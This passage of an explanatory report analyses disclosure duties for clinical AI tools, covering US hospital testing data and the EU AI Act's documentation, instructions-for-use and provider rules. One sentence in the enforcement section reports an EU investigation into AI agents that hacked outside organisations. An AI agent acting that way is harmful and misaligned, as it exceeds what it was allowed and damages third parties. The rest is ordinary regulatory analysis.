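| 80% | $80,000 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes, and keeps $65,000 |
| 60% | $60,000 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes, and keeps $45,000 |
| 40% | $40,000 | $30,000 | Yes | No, since it would keep only $25,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 | Makes no difference | No |

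If a convincing test costs $15,000, as in the last column, the two weakest vendors both stay silent. The hospital then pays $30,000 for either vendor's model and can't tell one that catches 40% of cases from one that catches 20%. Vendors complained that ONC's rule was costly, and the truer that is, the less a hospital can rely on them to disclose voluntarily.

The argument also assumes that the hospital can check what vendors tell it. If it can't, the vendor of the 20% model can claim 80%. A vendor can also give an unhelpful figure without lying, as Epic did with the defensible figure for its first sepsis model. When each vendor chooses its own definition of sepsis, a high figure doesn't prove that a model is good.

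A hospital can check a claim by testing the tool on its own patients, but many don't. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Among those that did, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Testing has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored models after putting them into use.

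Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "test" could be anything from a careful study to a quick look at a few cases. The figures also predate the source attributes, so they show that many hospitals were willing to test tools without a federal disclosure rule, but not whether the rule led any of them to test more or less.

Less is known about language models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions on local testing that covered only predictive AI. Yet 31.5% of hospitals already used generative AI inside their record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A newer survey paper is titled *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. So hospitals may be testing most of their risk scores, but it is unclear how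 many test the tools that write drafts and summaries.

A hospital that can check a vendor's claims still needs an alternative if it dislikes what it finds. In the example, four vendors compete for one buyer. In practice, Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their record vendor. MedTech Dive reports that 59% used models from other companies and a little over half had built their own. According to HIT Consultant, the 2024 figures were 80% for record vendors, 52% for other companies and 50% for models hospitals built themselves.

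Many hospitals therefore use models from more than one source and have some choice. But a hospital can't easily replace its record system, so a rival's sepsis model has to work inside it, where the record vendor's own model is already present. If the vendor's model comes as part of a larger contract, the vendor may also earn nothing extra by proving that the model is good.

The years before 2025 offer a rough test of the market argument, because ONC's rules did not yet require vendors to describe predictive models. Epic still gave its customers an accuracy range for its first sepsis model, but Michigan's independent check did not come until three years later. Epic's figures for the second version proved much more accurate. Competition and reputation probably do improve disclosure, but slowly, and mainly after someone with the skill to test a product has published the results.

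Few hospitals have that skill. Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system, or had built models themselves. Hospitals that skip testing may lack money or technical staff, underestimate the harm a model could do, or believe nobody requires testing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

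For now, the poorest hospitals also use less AI. A survey brief by ASTP (2025), as ONC was then called, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. HIT Consultant reports that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used it, compared with 37% of independent ones. As independent hospitals catch up, more buyers will be unable to test a tool or bargain hard for information about it.

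ASTP reported that billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. ONC's rule could cover predictive tools for this work. The FDA's guidance and the duty to search for biased tools generally don't cover them, and Colorado's law excludes routine scheduling. A hospital that wants to know how a scheduling model makes its predictions will have to ask for that information in the contract.

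## What must a model developer tell companies that build on its model in the EU?

In the EU, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model must give documentation to companies that want to build on it, which the US source attribute rule never required of OpenAI. But the EU's compulsory list is mostly technical specifications and doesn't include test results or known failures.

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act imposes this duty (the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026). It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the developer of a model as old as the original GPT-4, which Epic's summary tool in San Diego used, doesn't have to provide the documentation yet.

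### Who gets the documentation, and what is in it

Article 53 requires model developers to give documentation to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their own AI systems. Epic is one of these companies when it supplies its drafting tool to a Dutch hospital. A vendor can ask for the documents before choosing a model, so it can compare several. US hospitals could never use the source attributes this way.

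An annex to the Act sets out the minimum information a developer must provide, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page gives the full list. The table shows how a vendor building a tool that drafts replies to patients could use each item.

| Annex XII item | What the vendor could learn |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Whether the developer had medical correspondence in mind |
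| Acceptable use policy | Whether the developer forbids any medical uses |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and how to get it |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | Whether the model can work with software that searches the patient's record |
| Versions of related software | What the vendor has to keep up to date |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Roughly how expensive the model is to run |
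| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | How much of a record fits into one request |
| Licence | Whether the vendor may sell a product built on the model |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | How to connect the model to the record system |
| Type and origin of the training and test data, and how the developer curated it | In general terms, what the model learned from |

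A developer could fill in every row without reporting how often the model invents facts or that it tends to leave things out of summaries. The vendor would then know how to connect the model without knowing when its output is likely to be unreliable.

Under Article 53, the documentation must enable vendors to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to comply with their own duties under the Act. It must also contain the Annex XII items "at a minimum". These are separate conditions, so a developer that provides the Annex XII items but doesn't disclose a serious weakness has arguably broken the law. This reading seems right, since the first condition would otherwise add nothing. But "good understanding" is vague, the developer first decides what it requires, and a vendor can't easily object to the omission of a weakness it doesn't know about.

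The Commission can amend Annex XII in light of technological developments, so it might be able to add test results to the list without a new law.

### The fuller file for regulators

The Act requires developers to record test results in a separate file from the one they give to companies that build on the model. Under Article 53(1)(a), this technical documentation must cover the model's training and testing process and include "the results of its evaluation". The developer gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities.

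Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list for this file. The developer must describe how it obtained and selected its data, how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias, and how much computing power and energy it used. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

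There are good reasons to give regulators some information that customers don't get. A vendor has little use for the energy figures, and a detailed account of data selection could help a competitor copy the model. These reasons don't apply well to test results, because nobody can reconstruct a model from the rate at which it misses urgent symptoms, and the vendor needs that rate more than the regulator does.

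### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its transparency chapter includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who receives each piece of information. Signatories don't have to use the form, but they must document everything in it.

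| Information | Companies building on the model | Regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, or forbidden ones | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The AI Office gets a figure, national authorities a range |
| Origin of the data | Categories such as web crawling or user data | The same categories, plus how the developer obtained and selected the data |
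| Cleaning and filtering of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | No | Yes |
| Steps taken against bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | No | Yes |
| Test results | No field | No field, but a separate chapter covers models with systemic risk |

The EU form's lack of information on languages and bias could cause problems for vendors. A vendor selling a drafting tool in the Netherlands would want to know whether the model was trained on much Dutch text. In the US, ONC's rule required a vendor to describe steps to reduce bias, and the EU form would not have helped it do so.

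The form also lets a developer either describe the uses it intends or list the ones it restricts. If the developer lists only restrictions, a vendor may not know whether anyone designed or tested the model for medical text. The recommended lengths for the fields that go to vendors add up to only 1,120 words.

Signatories should make the standard fields available without being asked, but a vendor that wants more information has to request it. Signatories must publish contact details for such requests. They must then supply the additional information that the vendor needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its product, or to meet its own legal duties, within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances.

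This is the most useful part of the chapter for a vendor that knows what to ask. Epic could request any results OpenAI has on omissions in long medical summaries, or on whether the model accepts a patient's false claim about what her surgeon said. Epic's case would be especially strong if it were building a high-risk triage tool, because it would have to tell hospitals about the tool's accuracy and limits. But the Code only requires developers to share information, not to run new tests for a vendor. If OpenAI has never studied the problem, it may have little to share.

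Signatories must also update the documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, so a vendor or regulator investigating an old error could ask what the developer had written at the time.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A later list from the European Commission has 21 names, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission another adequate way to do so. The Code's 14-day limit doesn't apply to them.

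### When a vendor becomes the provider of the model

A platform vendor that fine-tunes a model heavily enough takes on the model developer's duties for its changes. The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how much fine-tuning triggers these duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines help companies work out whether they have a general-purpose model, whether they are its provider and whether an exemption applies.

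Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third as many computing operations as training the original.

For example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A vendor then fine-tunes the model on 5 million patient messages and replies of 400 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens.

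| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2 × 10^24 |
| Vendor's fine-tuning | 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^21 |

The vendor has used 0.06% of the threshold and would need more than 8 billion such messages to cross it, which no record company is likely to have. Changing the standing prompt involves no training, so it cannot make the vendor a model provider under this test.

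A vendor may not know how much computing power the original training took, since that figure on the form goes only to regulators. If the vendor can't estimate it, the guidelines provide a fixed number to use instead. This is a third of 10^23 operations (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The 10^23 comes from the Commission's working definition of a general-purpose model, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes as one trained with more than 10^23 operations and able to generate language.

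A vendor that used 10^23 operations to fine-tune the model in the example would be far below the true threshold of 2 × 10^24 but above the substitute of 3.3 × 10^22. It could therefore become a model provider because it lacked a number that the developer had.

Computing power is a convenient measure, but it doesn't reliably show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fraser and colleagues warned that fine-tuning on harmless examples can remove safety training, and a vendor can do this with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. But a much lower threshold would turn many small software companies into model providers. The current threshold leaves nearly all fine-tuning outside Article 53, so the record vendor's duties depend on the rules for the finished product.

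A vendor that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, because it can't be expected to describe training that another company carried out.

### Models that were never meant for Europe

Under the guidelines, a vendor that brings a model into the EU counts as its provider if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including the use of the model in products for that market. Otherwise, the developer remains the provider, even if the model reaches the EU inside another company's product.

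This is fair to a developer when a vendor ignores its terms. But the vendor then has to document a model whose training it never saw, and Article 53 does not require the developer to help. A US start-up should therefore read its model licence before selling a triage app in Amsterdam. If the licence excludes the EU, a different model is probably the safest choice.

### Open models and trade secrets

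Vendors that build on open models may receive none of this documentation. Article 53 exempts a developer from documenting its model for vendors and regulators if anyone may freely use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

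The guidelines interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A model with published weights does not qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or if its developer charges for access.

The exemption makes some sense, because a vendor with the weights can test the model as much as it likes and keep the same version for years. But the weights don't show where the training data came from or what problems the developer noticed during development. A large vendor can make up for some of this missing information with its own tests, but a small one may have chosen the open model because it was cheap, and may not have the staff to test it properly.

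Developers of closed models can also withhold information from vendors to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Some protection is reasonable, but Article 53, unlike Colorado's law, doesn't require developers to disclose that they have left something out. If a test result is missing, the vendor may be unable to tell whether the developer withheld it as a trade secret or never ran the test.

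Confidentiality can also keep information from organizations further along the chain. The Code's transparency chapter notes that recipients of the documentation must keep it confidential, so Epic might not be free to show a hospital what OpenAI had written about a model, even if it were willing to.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also evaluate models and restrict their sale.

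The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to dozens of companies according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects developers to have drafted their documentation already.

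Public reports suggest that the Commission has prioritised other issues. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described questions to developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission later asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. In November, campaigners were still urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

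The Commission understandably began with hacking, but none of these reports describes a case about a vendor that could not get adequate documentation.

A company that builds on a model can now complain about the model's developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company must explain why it qualifies to complain and give reasons for the complaint. The Commission also encourages supporting documents.

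A company that builds on a model can't complain to the Commission anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the developer can also obtain access to the file when it defends itself. A small software company might hesitate to accuse the supplier its whole product depends on, while a company as large as Epic could probably achieve more by calling the developer directly. A low number of complaints will therefore be weak evidence that vendors are satisfied.

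### What developers publish anyway

Public documents can fill some of the gaps in Annex XII, but their quality varies greatly. The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it builds its main model, what it discloses about the model itself, and how it distributes the model and monitors its use.

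| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 41 |

Scores rose partly because the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports in 2024, and several disclosed information they had not published before. Part of the later fall came from changes to the 2025 edition, which used harder indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek that scored poorly. The new indicators might also explain some of the drop in Meta's score from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, but changes in the group of companies can't.

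IBM scored 95 in 2025, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a lot if it wants to.

Mistral's score of 18 is consistent with its having signed the Code, because the Code requires disclosure to vendors but only encourages signatories to consider publishing the same information. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a developer's customers are badly informed. Developers can also earn points by publishing poor results, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is reliable.

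For a vendor, the most useful public document is often the system card, a report that some developers publish with a new model. System cards grew out of model cards but are much longer, sometimes over a hundred pages, and cover the developer's safety tests and protective measures as well as the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports tests of invented facts, sycophancy and resistance to malicious instructions. It also reports results on health conversations, which OpenAI scored against criteria written by doctors. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored about 46% on the hardest of these.

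Annex XII doesn't require developers to disclose any of these results. A vendor can therefore learn more about a model's weaknesses from a public document than from the information that developers must give vendors under EU law.

System cards give vendors limited information. The developer chooses the tests, and much of a typical card covers dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which have little to do with a drafting tool. An update may get only a short supplement, as when OpenAI documented GPT-5.1 (the model behind Emory's tool in April 2026) in an addendum to the GPT-5 card. Even a thorough card covers only the model, so the vendor still has to test its own product.

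### The hospital is not a downstream provider

A hospital that only uses an AI product has no rights under Article 53, however much it depends on the model inside. The Act gives downstream providers the documentation and the special right to complain. A Dutch hospital that switches on Epic's drafting tool isn't a downstream provider under the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, because it hasn't integrated a model into a system of its own.

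The general complaints form doesn't help the hospital either. On its *AI Act complaints tool* page, the European Commission tells users not to submit complaints about Articles 53 to 55 and directs companies that build on models to a separate channel.

An EU hospital that built its own drafting tool on an AI model and put the tool into service under its own name would be a downstream provider, and could ask the model's developer for documentation. If the hospital instead bought a tool with the same model from Epic, it would not have that right, and Article 53 would not require Epic to pass on anything it had received.

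## What must a platform vendor tell its customers in the EU?

In the EU, a platform vendor whose product is a high-risk AI system must give its customers instructions that include accuracy figures and known limits. For any other product, the AI Act does not require the vendor to tell a hospital or a bank how well the product works. The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

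Hospitals need these duties because the documentation that OpenAI must give Epic may never reach them. Instructions for use go directly to the hospital.

### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both cases. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including the one on medical devices.

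Annex III covers only specific uses within each area. For example, it includes software that scores people's creditworthiness but not software that scores only companies. A bank may therefore have a right to instructions for the tool it uses on personal loans but not for the one it uses on company loans.

AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product's safety law requires an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part that prevents or reduces danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. For example, the European Commission considers AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though efficiency is not a safety function. A sepsis model would probably be high-risk as a product itself, because EU medical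 device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Under both routes, the main question is what the vendor intends the system to be used for. The vendor answers it first, and a national authority supervises. The Commission's draft would stop vendors from avoiding the category in several easy ways:

- A vendor can't take a triage tool out of the category by requiring a nurse to confirm each score. The European Commission reasons that human review doesn't change what the tool is for.
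- A vendor can't split a triage tool into several harmless-looking parts. If the parts together influence a decision about a person, they count as one system.
- A vendor that markets a general chatbot for almost anything, without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, has a high-risk system. A line in the terms of service that forbids triage doesn't help if the sales material promotes it.

The one real exemption is for vendors that can show their Annex III system does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify. This would almost certainly rule out a triage score, because EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling.

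The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A vendor may also classify its system wrongly. If the vendor uses the exemption, it must register the system in an EU database, where a hospital can find it. If the vendor wrongly decides that the system is not on the list, the hospital receives no instructions and may not realise that it should have received them.

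### What the instructions must contain

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out their minimum contents in full. The table compares these with what a hospital needs to know about a tool.

| What the hospital needs to know | What Article 13 requires |
|---|---|
| The intended use | The intended purpose, and any known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or rights, including from foreseeable misuse |
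| The test results, and what counted as a correct answer | The level of accuracy and the metrics, but no explicit definition of a correct answer |
| When the output is unreliable | Known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy |
| Results for different patient groups | Included "when appropriate" |
| Whose records went into training and testing | Included "when appropriate" |
| Missed cases and false alerts at each possible score | Not listed |
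| The language model's name and version, and the standing prompt | Not listed |
| Which parts of the record the software sends to the model | Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" |
| How staff should check the output | Human oversight measures, and help with interpreting the output |
| Changes to the tool | Changes the vendor had already planned at the first official assessment, and maintenance, including software updates |

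Article 13's accuracy requirement is stronger than the one in the repealed US rule, under which ONC let vendors mark every test on outside data as unavailable. Article 13 requires vendors to state both the accuracy they measured and the accuracy "which can be expected". If a vendor learned that a hospital had measured much lower accuracy than the vendor had, it would struggle to defend still giving every customer the higher figure as the expected accuracy in its instructions.

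Epic would also have to disclose that its second sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of a patient's stay, since that is a known circumstance affecting accuracy. The item on misuse could also help, because it requires the instructions to mention any dangerous misuse the vendor can foresee, such as nurses using an adult triage tool on children.

Article 13 doesn't expressly require a vendor to explain how it defined sepsis, and Epic's definition was the main reason the accuracy figure for its first model misled people. A hospital could argue that an accuracy figure without a definition is neither complete nor clear. That argument seems right, but the hospital would need a regulator to agree. The vendor also chooses the metric, and an AUROC alone doesn't show how many false alerts staff will get.

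Article 13 has no exception for trade secrets, so a vendor can't leave out a required accuracy figure by calling it confidential. The instructions for most Annex III systems will also be public, because Annex VIII requires vendors to upload them to the EU database. A hospital could then compare two triage tools before buying either.

### What the hospital must do with them

The hospital's duties depend heavily on the vendor's instructions. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires a deployer to follow those instructions when using and monitoring a high-risk system. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

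Following a vendor's instructions is safe only if the instructions are good. Suppose the vendor of a sepsis model recommends the alert score that suited Emory. A hospital like Michigan would miss many patients if it followed the recommendation, and might worry that it was breaking the law if it lowered the score. Good instructions would explain how to choose a score locally instead of recommending a single score.

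Monitoring has a similar weakness. If a summary tool's instructions warn about invented facts but not about omissions, which are more common, a hospital can monitor exactly as instructed and still miss omissions.

Vendors also have an incentive to write demanding instructions. A vendor might require a clinician to check every triage score against the full record, knowing that a busy emergency department won't manage it. If something goes wrong, the vendor can point out that the hospital ignored the instructions. Before buying the tool, a hospital should therefore check whether it has enough staff to comply with the oversight section.

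As the deployer, the hospital must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, but in a product like Epic's, the vendor decides much of what the software takes from the record. The hospital must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for a proper evaluation. The Michigan team's study of the first sepsis model covered about ten months of hospitalisations, so a hospital planning a similar study should keep its logs for longer and make sure the contract gives it access to any that the vendor holds.

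Banks have an easier time with monitoring. A bank that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the Act's monitoring duty.

### How a hospital can become the provider

A hospital that changes an AI system can take over the vendor's legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which a deployer, reseller or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

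| What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system | A hospital group offers a vendor's triage tool to other hospitals under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A hospital replaces the language model inside a triage tool |
| Changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk | A hospital sets up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients |

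If the hospital only rebrands the tool, the two parties can divide the duties differently by contract. Article 25 also treats a manufacturer that sells a medical device under its own name as the provider of a high-risk AI safety component sold with it, even if another company developed that component.

The original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this duty more specific. Where the new provider needs them to comply with the Act, the original vendor must now supply:

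- technical documents that are sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- technical access, including for testing and validation.

This is much more than an ordinary deployer gets. A hospital that buys a triage tool and uses it as intended has no right under Article 25 to the technical documents or to test access. It gets those rights only if it takes on the provider's work, including the official assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

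A vendor can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that sells a chatbot for office work and does not want to support a hospital's experiment. The opt-out does not apply to a vendor whose system was already high-risk, so it mainly affects hospitals that find a new purpose for a product.

A hospital could demand this help from a general chatbot's vendor in very few cases, given the opt-out and the Commission's draft guidelines. A vendor that consistently rules out high-risk uses has probably opted out. If the vendor markets the chatbot for everything, the chatbot is high-risk from the start under the draft, so the hospital is an ordinary deployer and should get instructions for use. The duty to help is more useful for narrow products, such as a drafting tool whose vendor did not think to rule out triage.

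### The vendor's agreement with the model developer

A vendor that builds a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply the system's parts. The amended Article 25 explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. If Epic sells a triage tool that runs on an OpenAI model, the two companies must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help OpenAI will provide so that Epic can comply with the Act.

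An agreement between the platform vendor and the model developer could fill some of the gaps in the documentation that Article 53 requires. Epic has to tell hospitals about the triage tool's accuracy and foreseeable risks, so it can argue that it needs OpenAI's results on, for example, missed signs of urgency. ONC only assumed that vendors would get such information through their business relationships. But the EU lets the companies decide what goes into the agreement, and the AI Office may publish only voluntary template terms. A small vendor may have to accept whatever a large developer offers, and the hospital isn't a party to the agreement.

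Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need an agreement, but this exemption excludes general-purpose AI models. It is hard to see how a vendor and the developer of an open model would sign an agreement, since the vendor can download the model without ever contacting the developer.

The Digital Omnibus also added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that breach the duty to help a new provider or to have a written agreement. Many other breaches of the Act carry the same maximum fines.

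Article 25 protects trade secrets under its paragraph on helping a new provider. Oddly, the protection also covers the paragraph on product manufacturers, which contains no duty to disclose anything, but doesn't mention the one on written agreements. A model developer can still rely on ordinary trade secret law and ask for confidentiality terms. It would find it harder to argue that Article 25 entitles it to withhold something the vendor needs to comply.

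### Three uses in one hospital

Suppose a Dutch hospital uses AI for three jobs once the high-risk rules apply.

| Use | High-risk? | Who is the provider? | What the hospital can demand about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's tool drafts replies to patients | Probably not | Epic | Nothing |
| A tool that Epic sells for emergency triage ranks patients | Yes | Epic | Full instructions for use |
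| A general chatbot, whose vendor rules out medical use, ranks emergency patients | Yes | Probably the hospital | Little or nothing from the chatbot's vendor |

Drafting replies isn't among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The Dutch researchers argued that their tool was not a medical device, and if they are right, it isn't high-risk by either route. The hospital must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the Digital Omnibus softened this duty. But the Act doesn't require Epic to give the hospital any training material, such as a list of the tool's usual mistakes.

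The law therefore imposes the fewest duties for AI tools that draft replies, which hospitals have adopted most eagerly. There is some justification for this, because a full set of duties for every writing aid would be expensive and a clinician reads each draft. But that reading is a weaker safeguard than it seems, since most physicians in the simulation of AI-drafted replies missed each of the serious errors.

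Emergency triage brings the full set of duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads Annex III as covering systems intended to triage emergency patients. The Commission's draft states only that such systems "may qualify" as high-risk, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff.

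Products that combine several functions are harder to classify. Emory's tool, for example, marks some patients' messages as urgent. Those patients aren't in an emergency department, although some may need to be, so the tool's classification could depend largely on how the vendor describes it. Osborne Clarke warns that one high-risk module makes an entire system high-risk. But a triage tool wouldn't necessarily make all of Epic's record software high-risk, because the Commission's draft excludes functions that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A feature that drafts messages to patients could be excluded if it works independently of the triage score. If the software uses the score to decide what to write in those messages, Epic would have trouble arguing that the two functions are separate.

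The hospital with the chatbot is in the worst position because, as the provider, it must carry out the official assessment and write instructions for its own staff with little information about the product. It could arguably ask the developer of the underlying model for documentation under Article 53, but that documentation needn't include test results. It would also need a written agreement with the chatbot's vendor, which has no reason to sign one for a use it forbids. A hospital in this position would probably do better to buy a tool sold for triage.

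It isn't clear how much a hospital must do to change a product's purpose. A hospital that writes a triage prompt and installs the chatbot at the front desk has almost certainly changed it. A single nurse who pastes a patient's symptoms into the chatbot may only be misusing it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties originally had start dates in 2026 and 2027. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved both:

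| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage, hiring and personal credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A triage tool may be both an Annex III system and a medical device. The European Parliament and Council decided that the vendor of such a tool should follow the assessment procedure in device law, but set no separate start date. The earlier Annex III date probably applies, because the tool is still on that list.

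Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Vendors therefore have only part of the official technical guidance they were supposed to get, with about a year left before the first deadline.

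Hospitals may wait much longer for instructions on older products. The duties don't apply to a system that was on the EU market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold, so a vendor that sells a triage tool to one hospital in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to others for years without meeting Article 13. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

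Replacing the language model inside the tool might well count as a significant change, which gives vendors a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

The Digital Omnibus also opened a way to reduce the duties for medical devices. It moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules into machinery law but left medical devices under the Act's rules. By 2 August 2027, however, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit some of the Act's requirements there, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. It can limit Articles 13 and 25, among others, but not Article 26. If it did, hospitals would still have to follow a device's instructions, but device law might determine more of what those instructions contain.

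### Products with an unnamed model inside

The AI Act doesn't expressly require a vendor to tell its customers which company's language model is inside a product. Even for a high-risk system, Article 13 requires only the identity of the provider, so the instructions for Epic's triage tool would have to name Epic but not OpenAI. Regulators can learn more from the vendor's technical file, which under Annex IV must describe, where relevant, the vendor's use of pre-trained systems from other companies, but the hospital has no general right to see that file.

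If a product isn't high-risk, Article 13 doesn't entitle a hospital to know which model it uses, and the hospital may never find out. The researchers in San Diego knew which model Epic's summary tool used, which helped them interpret the tool's faults. A Dutch hospital using a summary tool outside the high-risk category might not have that information.

A hospital that doesn't know the model's name can't look up the developer's published safety tests or check whether other users have reported problems with the model. It also can't tell whether two products from different vendors use the same model and might therefore fail in the same way, which matters if the hospital uses one to check the other.

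Vendors have some reasons not to name the models they use. The name may help competitors, and a vendor that sends different requests to different models has no single name to give, though it could list them all and update the list when they change. The name alone wouldn't show how well the product works, but providing it would take very little effort.

### Criticism of the split between provider and deployer

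Critics argue that the Act's two main roles, provider and deployer, don't match how organisations build and use AI. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the distinction may become less clear as more businesses ask for systems trained on their own data, and that one organisation may hold both roles for the same system.

Hospitals can train Epic's second sepsis model on their own past patients, and the legal effect of doing so could depend on Epic's initial assessment as well as on the hospital's actions. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment. If Epic had planned for local training, the hospital would remain a deployer and Epic would have to describe the change in the instructions. Otherwise, the same training could make the hospital the provider.

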